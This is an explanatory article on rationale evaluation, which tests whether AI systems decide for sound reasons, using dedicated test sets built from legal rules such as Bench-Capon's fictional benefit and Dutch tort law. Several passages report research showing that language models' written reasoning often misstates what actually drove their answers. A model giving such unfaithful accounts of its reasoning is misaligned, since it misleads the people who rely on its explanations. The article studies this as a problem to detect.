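# Evaluating an AI system's reasoning when no domain rules are available to define good reasoning

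## What does it mean to test a model's reasons rather than its answers?

Rationale evaluation tests whether an AI system reaches its decisions for the right reasons. An ordinary test measures the share of cases that the system answers correctly. That share can be high even when the system relies on irrelevant factors, if those factors happen to lead to the same answers as the relevant ones in the test cases. Researchers in AI and law, the field that studies artificial intelligence in legal decisions, developed rationale evaluation to detect such systems, using test cases they build from the known rules of a domain. Many tasks that people now give to AI systems have no such rules, or none that anyone has written down.

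The best-known example of a system that is right for the wrong reason is a classifier that tells wolves from huskies. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. The researchers then showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted it to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of the pictures drove the answers, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

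The sample is small, and the researchers made the classifier bad on purpose, but their paper also describes a program whose flaw was unintended. It sorted online discussion posts into Christian and atheist ones, and got 94.0% right on the usual test posts but only 57.3% on a fresh collection of web pages about the same two subjects. The posts contained giveaways, such as header lines and authors' names, that the web pages lacked. A second version, trained on posts with many of these giveaways removed, got 88.6% on the usual test and 69.0% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by test score would have picked the first version, even though it did worse on the web pages.

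Calling snow a wrong reason requires knowing that a wolf on grass is still a wolf. The students knew this without being told, and it is all a tester needs to know to find a photograph of a wolf on grass.

### Reasons in use and reasons in words

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) defines a rationale as the knowledge structure, such as a rule, that can justify a decision. One of its examples is a fictional benefit, invented by Trevor Bench-Capon in 1993, for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions. They must have reached pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid at least four of the last five contributions, be the patient's spouse, not be absent from the United Kingdom, and have no more than £3,000 in capital. They must also live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient,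 or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient. The whole rule is the rationale for a decision about the benefit, and each condition is a rationale element that can be tested separately.

A trained model's "rationale" can mean two different things. The operative rationale is the pattern that governs the model's decisions, whatever the model says about them. For the wolf classifier, it was roughly "snow means wolf". An operative rationale need not be this simple, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that any interpretation of a model only approximates its reasoning process and so loses information. The written rationale is the explanation or chain of reasoning that a model puts into words. The wolf classifier had none, but language models will produce one for almost any answer, and it often reads like a derivation.

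*State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that a model's reasoning text is often not an accurate record of the process that produced its answer. The text can leave out factors that affected the final answer, and researchers have trained language models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer accurately. Reading what a model wrote is therefore not the same as finding out how it decides.

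### Four properties that come apart

Cor Steging, in a seminar talk called *Responsible AI*, asks three things of a good AI system: that it make the right decisions, make them for the right reasons, and explain why it made them. The last demand needs splitting, because an explanation can be true of the model or merely convincing. That leaves four properties:

- Accuracy: the answer is correct.
- Soundness: the operative rationale agrees with the reasoning that the domain requires.
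- Faithfulness: the written rationale reflects the operative one.
- Plausibility: the written rationale seems right to a reader.

Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy over many cases are matters of degree, but this example treats each as a yes or no. Suppose a credit union lends to any member who joined at least two years ago and whose monthly repayment would stay below a fifth of monthly income. An applicant joined six years ago, and the repayment would take a tenth of her income, so the right answer is to lend. A loan officer who knows the rule and sees only the file judges plausibility. Here are four ways a model might handle her application.

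| What governs the decision | What the model decides and writes | Accurate | Sound | Faithful | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's postcode | Lend: long membership, affordable repayments | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The applicant's postcode | Lend: most past applicants from this postcode qualified | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Both conditions of the rule, but a clerk has typed her income with a digit missing | Refuse: repayments too large for her income | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
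| Both conditions of the rule | Lend: she wants the money for a new kitchen | Yes | Yes | No | No |

For any two of the four properties, each appears without the other in at least one row, so no property logically implies another. How often a system has one without the other in practice has to be tested by experiment, and the results vary.

The gap between accuracy and the quality of written reasoning seems to be closing in the strongest models. *DPrivBench* (2026) tests language models on yes-or-no questions about differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. A strong language model then graded the reasoning behind the correct answers, and found nearly all of it sound for GPT-5.5-High and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Their predecessors, GPT-5-High and Gemini-3-Pro, almost always argued in the right direction, but many of their proofs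 were incomplete or mathematically unsound. The weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash did much worse on both direction and proof quality, despite fairly high accuracy. These grades apply to the written proof and measure what Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, call validity, which means that each step is correct under the rules of the problem domain and that the steps fit together and support the conclusion. A valid proof is good evidence of a sound operative rationale only if the proof is also faithful to that rationale.

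Accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. *RFEval* (2026) tests reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, by inserting reasoning that argues for a wrong answer. A model that follows the inserted text faithfully will then tend to answer wrongly. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the study found a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlation may be specific to this setting, because the design itself produces some of the faithful wrong answers, but it gives no support for inferring faithfulness from a test score.

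A coherent explanation does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam with and without an irrelevant passage added to the questions. The passage cut the probability of a correct answer from 0.622 to 0.491, but the explanations stayed coherent, so a reader relying on them would not have noticed the drop.

Faithfulness and soundness are perhaps the easiest pair to confuse, since both sound like "giving the real reason". *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu, who distinguishes a faithful explanation, which describes the model's own decision process, from a correct argument for the task. US credit law illustrates the difference. When a lender refuses an application, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Interp 9*, an official commentary, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors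 actually considered or scored". The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender that refused people by postcode and said so would meet this requirement, even if it broke other laws.

An accurate list of the factors a model uses does not show whether the model combines them properly. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij trained neural networks on the hospital-visit benefit and examined them with SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. One network was almost perfectly accurate on ordinary cases, and SHAP gave high impact to distance and patient type, as expected from the rule. Yet the network often failed on cases that depended on the distance condition alone. SHAP's results made the network's reasoning look sound even though it combined the right factors incorrectly.

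Plausibility is the easiest of the four to measure, since it takes only readers' opinions, which makes it a tempting substitute for the others. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the interpretation faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation can never measure more than this, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool, because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model decides. In a more serious example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a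 convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In *QUACKIE* (2020), Rychener, Renard and colleagues observe that many developers of explanation methods have measured plausibility when they meant to measure faithfulness, often without acknowledging it.

The four properties also differ in what a tester has to know. Testing accuracy requires an answer key. Testing faithfulness requires a way to find out what drives the model, but no answer key, since wrong decisions have explanations too. Testing soundness is the most demanding, because the tester must both find out what drives the model and know what should drive it.

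### How much of the right reasoning can anyone state?

Rationale evaluation tests whether a system's reasoning is sound, so the method depends on how much people can say about the reasoning that a domain requires. Domain knowledge is explicit when someone has stated it precisely enough to construct cases and fix their right answers. The rules for the hospital-visit benefit are explicit in this sense. If a man and a woman are both 62 and meet the other five conditions, she gets the benefit and he does not. A dedicated test set is a collection of such cases, in which the right answer depends on only one rationale element. A system that has not learned the age condition will do badly on the set that tests it. Real statutes can be this precise too. Steging and colleagues wrote out the duty to repair damage in the Dutch civil code as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible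 cases, each with a definite answer.

Other legal standards specify much less. In American negligence law a person must take "reasonable care", and Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* reproduces the version in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. The Restatement names three primary factors, which are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of precautions, but it doesn't assign them weights. A tester can still be sure of the extremes. A shopkeeper who leaves a cellar hatch open in a dark corridor, when closing it takes a second, has not taken reasonable care. But the factors don't settle whether a farmer must spend a year's profit to fence a pond that children sometimes pass, so a court has to weigh them and decide. Knowledge of this kind is partially explicit, meaning that people can state some rationale elements but not the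 whole rationale.

A domain is open when nobody has stated any rationale element precisely enough to build a dedicated test set. Essay quality is an example. A teacher can say that one essay argues better than another, and colleagues may well agree, but a tester cannot work out from "argues well" how to write two essays that differ only in that respect, or what mark each should get.

Explicit, partially explicit and open domains lie on a scale, and parts of a single task can fall at different points on it. Even essay writing has explicit rules for spelling and citation format. Experts can also help make a domain more explicit. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) uses a model of the right to a fair trial, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, that researchers had built with legal experts. The model breaks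 the verdict down into five issues and, below those, 32 yes-or-no questions about a case, which makes it far more explicit than the phrase "fair trial". Answering those questions for a real case still takes a legal expert, though, and the law's interpretation changes, so a case that counted as a violation twenty years ago might not count as one today.

Some experimental evidence suggests that domains differ in this way. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) had language models judge written work using criteria based on knowledge of each field instead of generic ones. Agreement among the judges rose in codified fields, where professionals share standards such as citation conventions. In literature it fell by 0.06, which the paper attributes to aesthetic disagreements that the generic criteria had hidden. The drop is small, and agreement among language models is only indirect evidence about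 a field, but a drop is what one would expect if literature had fewer shared standards.

For domains without a ready knowledge structure, Steging's advice is to "Test what you do know." A reasonably careful tester can find a fair amount to test. But in essay grading, the criteria people can state precisely are mostly the ones that matter least. A model could pass every test of spelling and citation while grading the argument by its length. A tester might well suspect this and still have no account of good argument to compare the model against. This leaves open what "the right reasons" can mean in a test when nobody can say what they are.

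## How does rationale evaluation work when the rules are known?

When someone can state the rules in full, a tester can check a model's reasons without looking inside it, by counting its mistakes on dedicated test sets. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented the hospital-visit benefit for an experiment of this kind. He wanted to know whether a neural network could learn to decide legal cases from past decisions alone, and whether it would decide them for acceptable reasons. The second question would have been hard to answer using a real area of law, because a tester can't judge the network's reasons if nobody fully understands the law. So he made up six conditions for the benefit and wrote a program that generated applicants, along with the right decision for each.

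*Arguments, rules and cases in law* (Steging, Renooij and colleagues, 2023) ranks the conditions by how hard they are expected to be to learn. The easiest are the two yes-or-no conditions, that the applicant is the patient's spouse and is not absent from the country. Next are the capital limit, which is a single threshold, and the contributions condition, which requires any four of the five. Pensionable age is harder because the threshold depends on sex. Distance is the hardest because living far away counts in favour of an out-patient's spouse and against an in-patient's. The conditions use 12 facts about an applicant. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant numbers to see whether they would mislead the networks.

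He trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of units between input and output), on 2,400 applicants each. Half of the applicants met all six conditions. The program made each of the others fail one chosen condition and set the remaining facts at random, so most failed other conditions too. The networks decided 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases correctly, in that order.

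Bench-Capon then generated applicants who met every condition except, possibly, pensionable age. Their ages ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both sexes. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted practically all of them, including small children. The third network responded to age and sex, but it accepted people who were far too young and set the age thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied distance and patient type in the same way, all three networks accepted everybody.

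A network can ignore two of six conditions and still be right about 99% of the time. Bench-Capon calculated this for 1,200 applicants who should be refused, 200 of them designed to fail each condition. A network that checks only whether the applicant is the patient's spouse catches the 200 designed to fail that condition and about half of the other 1,000, who fail it by chance, for a total of 700. Checking two conditions catches 1,000, checking three catches 1,125, and checking four catches 1,175. The network that checks four also accepts all 1,200 eligible applicants, so it makes only 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 98.95%. On new test cases where every refused applicant failed exactly one condition, the three networks scored between 72% and 77%.

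### The three steps

Steging and colleagues turned this experiment into a general method. They compare it to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time using inputs for which they know the right output. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary test cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Choose rationale elements, and use expert knowledge to build a dedicated test set for each.
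3. Run the model on these sets and compare its output with the right answers.

The first step assumes that a model's reasons are worth examining only if its answers are good, and how good they must be depends on the application. The second step uses the domain's rules. The third step needs only the model's outputs, so the method works for any kind of model.

Steging and colleagues give the example of an 84-year-old woman who meets all six conditions. She paid four of her five contributions, missing only the first, is married to the patient and is not absent from the UK. She has £1,569 in capital and lives 74 miles from the hospital, where her husband is an out-patient. Changing only her age and sex produces new test cases. She would still qualify at 60 but not at 55. A man with otherwise identical details would be refused at 60 and accepted at 65. Because the other five conditions hold in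 all four versions, only the age condition can change the answer. The remaining facts can also vary, as long as those five conditions still hold. For example, another applicant might have £2,900 and live ten miles from a hospital where his wife is an in-patient.

The full age-gender set contains 40,000 such cases, 1,000 for each combination of sex and age, with ages in multiples of five. In total, 42.5% of the applicants qualify. Sixty is the only age in the set at which sex matters, so a model that used 65 as the pensionable age for everyone would be wrong only about 60-year-old women and would score 97.5%. That score could easily suggest that the model had learned the whole condition, which is one reason to plot its output against age, separately for men and women, as Steging and colleagues did in the third step.

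### Repeating the experiment and retraining the networks

Steging and colleagues repeated Bench-Capon's experiment with modern software. They also ran it with 50,000 training cases to check whether the original networks had failed for lack of data. The table gives the results for networks with one hidden layer, as average percentages over 50 runs. "Ordinary" cases are like those in Bench-Capon's first training set. In "single-failure" cases, every refused applicant fails exactly one condition.

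| Training cases | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age-gender set | Patient-distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.4 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

More data did not solve the problem. With 50,000 ordinary training cases, the networks scored 99.8% on the ordinary test but only 60.2% on the age-gender set, where refusing everybody would score 57.5%. On the patient-distance set, where half of the applicants qualify, they scored 64.4%.

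The networks improved when they were trained on a different selection of cases, in which each refused applicant failed only one condition. No other failure could then reveal the answer, so a network had to learn every condition to do well. After training on 50,000 such cases, the networks scored 98.5% and 97.2% on the two dedicated sets, and almost as well as before on the ordinary test. Steging and colleagues' plots for networks with three hidden layers show the output rising at 60 for women and 65 for men, the correct ages. Bench-Capon had tried the same remedy in 1993 with 2,400 cases. His networks then got the five-year difference between the sexes right but accepted both 15 years too early, and the network with three hidden layers never learned the task properly.

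Even such small networks can learn the two conditions. Steging and colleagues tested this by reducing the benefit's rules to just these conditions and removing the irrelevant numbers. Networks with one hidden layer, trained on ordinary cases, then scored 99.7% on the age-gender set and 97.8% on the patient-distance set. In the full problem, however, the ordinary training cases let the networks reach almost perfect accuracy without learning both conditions.

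How much this matters in practice depends on what real applicants are like. Bench-Capon suggests that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so those refused would tend to fail only one or two conditions, and narrowly. If so, a model trained on randomly generated applicants would do much worse on real ones than its test score implies, but it would learn more if trained on real applications. Bench-Capon did not consider the argument conclusive, since it assumes that claimants roughly understand the rules.

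Retraining later became the fourth step of the method. The tester uses the results of the dedicated tests to design new training data, retrains the model, and repeats the tests. In the benefit experiments, designing the data meant generating single-failure cases, which requires knowing the conditions in advance.

### A real statute

The benefit is fictional, and a critic could object that Bench-Capon chose its conditions to be awkward. Steging and colleagues therefore applied the method to a real law, the Dutch duty to repair damage in Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the civil code. They reduced it to five conditions. There must be damage, the act must have caused it, the act must be unlawful, and the act must be imputable to the person who did it. Fifth, if the act breached a statutory duty, that duty must exist to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. An act is imputable if it results from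 the person's fault, or from a cause for which the law or common opinion holds the person answerable.

There is a duty to repair in 112 of the 1,024 possible cases. The dedicated set for imputability contains 128 cases in which the other four conditions hold, and 87.5% of these are imputable. (The formulas printed in the papers attach the names "unlawfulness" and "imputability" to each other's conditions. The test sets are unaffected, since 128 cases with 87.5% imputable is exactly what results from varying fault, law and common opinion.)

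When the training data covered every possible case, networks with one or two hidden layers scored 100% on all the tests. This is not much of an achievement, because a lookup table of all the cases would do the same. The more realistic experiment used 500 training cases, which covered about 35% of the possible ones. Steging and colleagues report that a network with three hidden layers then had a general accuracy of 98.2% and scored 91.5% on the imputability set.

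The network's score of 91.5% is only slightly above the 87.5% that always answering "yes" would get on this set. On cases that were not imputable, where the right output is 0, its mean output was 0.875, so it mostly found a duty to repair whether or not the act was imputable. In his seminar talk, Steging also gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which corrects for this kind of imbalance between "yes" and "no" cases. The MCC is 1 for perfect answers and around 0 for answers unrelated to the right ones. On the imputability set it was 0.2582.

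The general test could hardly have revealed the problem. Of the 912 possible cases without a duty to repair, only 16 fail on imputability alone. Cases without a duty make up half of the general test, so a network that ignored imputability would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, people in those 16 kinds of case would have to pay for damage that was neither their fault nor otherwise their responsibility.

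### The right to a fair trial

The third, much larger domain is the experts' model of Article 6, in which a violation requires all five issues to hold, and the issues depend on the answers to the 32 yes-or-no questions, called base factors. Steging and colleagues generated artificial cases and used the model to determine their verdicts, so that a legal expert would not have to answer the questions for every real judgment.

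They first trained networks on 5,000 cases, half of them violations. For each issue, they then built a test set of another 5,000 cases in which the other four issues held and the factors behind the chosen issue varied at random. After testing, they retrained the networks on 5,000 tailored cases in which every non-violation failed on exactly one issue. The table shows the average MCC over 100 runs, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

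| Test set | Original training data | Tailored training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The flaws were much milder here than in the benefit experiment. As one would expect, the networks had learned issues 3 and 5, which have more complicated rules, less well than the others. Issue 1 depends on a single factor, and issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to be present. Tailored training improved results on issues 3 and 5, and the score on the ordinary test also rose slightly, whereas it had fallen slightly in the benefit experiment.

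Real legal data is rarely so plentiful or so clean, so the researchers degraded the training data in three ways and left the test cases unchanged. First, they varied the number of training cases from 10 to 40,000. Tailored data gave better results throughout, and its advantage was greatest when cases were few, as they often are in AI and law. Here the researchers went past the first step of their method and also examined inaccurate networks, which improved with tailoring too.

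Next they made the data inconsistent by flipping a share of the factors between true and false without changing the verdicts. Tailored training still did better on the ordinary test when they flipped less than 30% of the factors, and on the dedicated sets up to roughly 40%. With more flipping, both kinds of network dropped to an MCC of zero or below. At 30%, an average case has about ten wrong factors out of 32, and an archive with that many errors would be very badly kept. Finally, they replaced some factors with a value halfway between true and false to represent unknown facts. Scores fell as more facts went missing, but tailored training kept its lead until no facts were left.

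These results are encouraging for the method, but random damage is an easier test than real damage. When courts change how they read a law, related factors change together, or the same facts lead to a different verdict. Steging and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest flipping verdicts or clusters of factors in future work. They also point out that someone who has the complete model of Article 6 would do better to use it directly than to train a network on its output. They trained the networks to test the method, because checking whether it finds the flaws that are there requires a complete set of rules.

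### Why a list of important features is not enough

A tester who wants to know what drives a network could use an explanation tool instead of building test sets. Two popular tools are SHAP and LIME. SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for an output among the inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in their paper on wolves and huskies, makes small changes to a case and fits a simple model to how the output responds. Both give each input a number showing how strongly and in which direction it pushed the decision.

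Steging and colleagues applied both tools to networks trained on the hospital-visit benefit. For the networks trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP showed that sex and patient type were not among the 20 most influential inputs, and that distance had about as much influence as the irrelevant numbers. Anyone who knew the rules could have seen from these results that something was wrong.

SHAP did not reveal the problems with the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, even though these networks scored poorly on the dedicated sets. Sex was the only relevant input without a high impact, which was easy to explain away because sex only matters between the ages of 60 and 65. The 120 LIME explanations that the researchers examined did not contradict SHAP.

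This is because such a list shows which inputs a network uses but not how it combines them. Whether someone living 74 miles from the hospital is eligible depends on whether their spouse is an in-patient or an out-patient. A network that had learned the distance condition backwards would accept people who lived nearby if their spouse was an out-patient, and people who lived far away if their spouse was an in-patient. It would depend on distance and patient type as heavily as a network with the correct rule, so the two lists would look alike. Dedicated test cases would distinguish the networks, because the first would get every patient-distance case wrong.

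Bench-Capon had run into the same difficulty in 1993 with a cruder technique, which reversed a network so that it took the decision as input and produced the applicant's facts as output. Facts that matter should have values far from the neutral 0.5. Being a spouse scored 0.995, but distance scored 0.56 and patient type 0.409, and two of the irrelevant numbers ranked above sex. SHAP clearly improves on this, as it did pick out distance and patient type in the networks trained on 50,000 cases.

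An explanation tool can therefore reveal an unsound rationale when a relevant input is missing or an irrelevant one ranks high, but a list with all the right inputs does not establish that the rationale is sound. A high score on a dedicated test set is better evidence, but only for the element that the set targets and only in cases where the other conditions hold. Steging and colleagues built such sets for only two of the benefit's six conditions. The main evidence for the other four is the single-failure test, which covers all six at once and so cannot show which condition caused a mistake.

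### From small networks to language models

All of these experiments used small networks that take a row of numbers as input. The same group has since studied language models. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generated puzzles about witnesses who accuse each other of lying. Each puzzle states its own rule, which is to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. Suppose Alice says that the train is late, and Bob says that Alice is lying. Then one should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie adds that Bob is lying, one should believe Alice again. A program generates the puzzles and their answers, so testers can always produce new ones that were not in any model's training data, and can make them harder by adding witnesses.

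In the simplest puzzles the witnesses form a chain, each accusing the one before. The researchers tested seven models available in January 2025 on chains of up to 25 witnesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 77.3% correctly and GPT-4o 72.3%. Most models did better on chains with an odd number of witnesses, where the right answer is always "yes". GPT-4o almost always solved chains of two, but did poorly on even-numbered chains of four or more. The researchers suspect a bias towards accepting the first statement. They tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview on only 75 puzzles because it was expensive to run, and it solved them all.

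o1-preview sometimes explained its answers by stating that chains with an odd number of witnesses give "yes" and those with an even number give "no". This is correct for chains, but the rule about witnesses doesn't imply it in general. If Bob and Charlie both accuse Alice, there are again three witnesses, but one should not believe her. A model that only counted witnesses would get every chain right but this puzzle wrong, so puzzles with several accusers of the same witness can detect a shortcut that chains cannot. The researchers included such puzzles, and gave o1-preview 262 that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. It solved 91.6% of them. All its mistakes were on puzzles where the right answer was "no", though that alone does not show that it was counting.

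The models in this study are now old, and Steging and colleagues expected that newer ones might solve the puzzles. A more important limitation is that the study only partly extends rationale evaluation. It scores answers, and the researchers name evaluating the reasoning behind them as a next step, which they have not taken. The puzzles also include the rule in the question, so they test whether a model can apply a rule it has just read, whereas the benefit and tort law experiments tested which rule a network had learned from examples. Utrecht University's *Correct Reasoning in Hybrid Intelligence*, a page on the group's current project, describes plans for more generated benchmarks based on legal reasoning tasks.

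*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) gave GPT 5.4 30 recent cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Law students and language models judged the quality of its legal assessment, and paid less attention to whether it had predicted the court's decision. This is closer to what lawyers do than puzzles about late trains, but the students judged the written rationale. To find out whether an issue under Article 6 governs the model's decisions, a tester would still need pairs of cases that differ only on that issue.

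## What domain knowledge does the method need, and what fails without it?

To build pairs of cases that differ on one issue only, a tester has to know more than the wording of a rule. This is easy to miss in the hospital-visit benefit, because Bench-Capon invented the rule, the facts and the applicants together. The method presupposes five separate things:

1. A vocabulary of relevant factors, such as age, sex and distance from the hospital.
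2. A way to read those factors off raw cases.
3. A rule that fixes the right answer for a constructed case.
4. The ability to vary one rationale element while the others stay satisfied.
5. A list of the rationale elements there are.

A domain can have some of these and lack others, and where the method breaks down depends on which is missing.

### Taking the knowledge away piece by piece

A tester who has the benefit office's files and decisions but doesn't know which of the 64 recorded facts matter can still measure a network's accuracy, which is the method's first step. She can't begin the second step because she doesn't know which facts to vary. Testing every fact and every pair would be laborious, since there are 2,016 pairs, and she couldn't skip the pairs because some facts, such as patient type, matter only in combination with another. Even if she found every fact and pair that changes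 the network's output, she would know only what the network uses, not what it should use. She couldn't identify the relevant facts by inspecting the network either. Bench-Capon found that the raw weights gave no sign that sex was more important than some of the irrelevant numbers. He could trace its effect only because he knew that it should matter together with age.

The vocabulary also has to be fine enough to express the rule's conditions. Steging and colleagues describe an earlier project that mined rules from the same data, using an algorithm that could handle only yes-or-no facts. The researchers sorted ages into under 60, 60 to 64, and over 64, taking these cut-offs from the rule itself. Someone who didn't know the rule might have chosen cut-offs of 50 and 70, which could not express the age condition.

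In the benefit data, each applicant is already a row of numbers. Suppose the office kept letters instead, and one woman wrote that her husband has been on the ward since Tuesday and that she takes two buses to see him. Someone would have to decide whether he is an in-patient and how many miles she travels. Without those decisions, the tester can't assemble dedicated test sets from real applicants or check that invented applicants resemble real ones. Steging and colleagues avoided this problem with Article 6 by using artificial cases. Models that predict the court's verdicts from the text of real cases are right about 80% of the time, but the models' rationale remains largely unexplored.

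Generating text from factors is much easier. Steging and colleagues wrote a program for the lying-witness puzzles that first sets who accuses whom, then fills in the sentences from lists of 474 names and 90 statements. A similar program could write letters for invented applicants, though a model might handle such uniform letters well and still misread real ones.

If the tester knows that age and sex matter, but not how, she can still invent a man and a woman who are both 62 and otherwise alike, and run the model on them. But the third step compares the model's output with the right answers, and she has none. She can only report that the model accepts the woman and refuses the man. She doesn't need the exact rule, though. If she knew only that the benefit is for people of roughly retirement age, she could mark a 30-year-old as ineligible and a 90-year-old as eligible, which would have been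 enough to catch the networks that accepted small children. Bench-Capon also ran similar experiments with blurred limits instead of sharp ones, and reports broadly identical results.

A tester can easily vary one element at a time in the benefit because its six conditions use separate facts. Suppose instead that the capital limit rose from £3,000 to £6,000 at the age of 70. An applicant with £4,000 would fail both the age and capital conditions at 55 and meet both at 75, so a tester couldn't tell which condition had changed the model's answer.

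Dutch tort law has an overlap of this kind. Breaching a statutory duty can make an act unlawful, but it also triggers the fifth condition, which concerns the duty's purpose. The other three conditions hold in 224 possible cases. To test unlawfulness, Steging and colleagues use only the 168 in which the fifth condition is no obstacle. A tester who overlooked the overlap and judged all 224 by unlawfulness alone would expect a duty to repair in 42 cases where the law imposes none, and so would mark a perfect network wrong on all 42.

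Without a list of the elements, a tester can still carry out all three steps and see no sign of a problem. If she knows four of the benefit's conditions and believes there are only four, she may wrongly treat the results as an evaluation of the whole rationale.

### Testing with part of the rule

This tester is following Steging's advice, given in a single line under "future work" in his 2022 talk, to test what one does know. The advice takes some care to follow.

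Suppose an evaluator knows the conditions on marriage, absence, capital and contributions, but not those on age and distance. She might invent applicants who meet the four conditions she knows, set everything else at random, and label them all eligible. With ages and distances anywhere between 0 and 100, only about 19% of them would actually be eligible. A perfect model would classify the other 81% as ineligible and fail her test, while a model that checked only her four conditions would pass.

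She can avoid this by starting from applicants the office accepted. If the office decided correctly, these people meet every condition, including any she doesn't know. She then changes one fact, for example raising someone's capital from £1,569 to £5,000, and knows that the right answer is now a refusal. This works as long as the fact she changes isn't part of a condition she doesn't know.

A test set that targets one condition can show that a model's rationale is unsound even if the evaluator doesn't know the other conditions. For example, if applicants must be married to the patient, a model that accepts someone who isn't has an unsound rationale. Passing the test set is evidence only about the condition it targets.

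Suppose the model checks only the tester's four conditions and ignores the other two. It scores 100% on all four dedicated sets. By Bench-Capon's estimate, it also decides 98.95% of ordinary cases correctly, so it passes the first step. His estimate assumes that a randomly generated applicant fails any given condition half the time, and so meets all four about 6% of the time. With the value ranges that Steging and colleagues used, applicants meet all four only 1.4% of the time. The model would then make about six mistakes in 2,400 cases and score 99.8%. The tester would approve it even though it ignores age when deciding who gets a pensioners' benefit.

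Those few mistakes are her only clue. In each, the office refused an applicant who meets all four of her conditions. If she looked up these applicants' files, she might notice that many of them were young. But Steging and colleagues note that real decisions about welfare benefits often contain many errors, so she could reasonably attribute a 1% discrepancy to clerical mistakes.

She would be more likely to notice the model's flaw from its accuracy if each refused applicant failed only one condition. The same model would then accept a third of the people it should refuse, and if half of all applicants were eligible, its accuracy would drop to 83.3%. But she can't tell which kind of data she has, because she would need to know the conditions to check whether the refused applicants failed one of them or several. Bench-Capon makes this point about training cases.

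Earlier work on the benefit data gives little support to the idea that a model which has learned four conditions has probably learned the rest. Bench-Capon's networks did badly on age and distance. In 2003 a rule-learning program called HeRo produced a theory that was reportedly very accurate but, according to Steging and colleagues, left out contributions. In another project, an expert supplied arguments to explain why the program had misclassified particular cases. Contributions again caused the most trouble, and the expert had to explain six cases before the rules were almost right.

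Different learning methods overlooked different conditions, and success on some conditions was a poor predictor of success on others. There is probably also a bias, because the elements people find easiest to state are often simple, and a model is more likely to have learned simple ones.

### When nobody can state any element

An open domain has no dedicated test sets by definition. The more substantial claim is that data cannot make up for the missing knowledge. The argument for it has four premises:

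1. Many rules fit any finite collection of decided cases, and these rules disagree about other cases.
2. More cases of the same kind will not reliably separate the rules.
3. A dedicated test set needs cases on which the right rule disagrees with its rivals, together with the right answers.
4. Only domain knowledge can supply those cases and answers.

The first premise is mathematical. In *A2RBench*, a benchmark of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from examples, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) consider the pairs [1, 2] → [2, 4] and [3, 4] → [6, 8]. The obvious rule is to double each number, but the formula 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) also fits for any value of c, because the added term is zero at all four numbers. If c is 0, the formula turns 5 into 10, and if c is 1, it turns 5 into 34. Further examples would exclude some of these formulas, but one could always write others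 with more factors.

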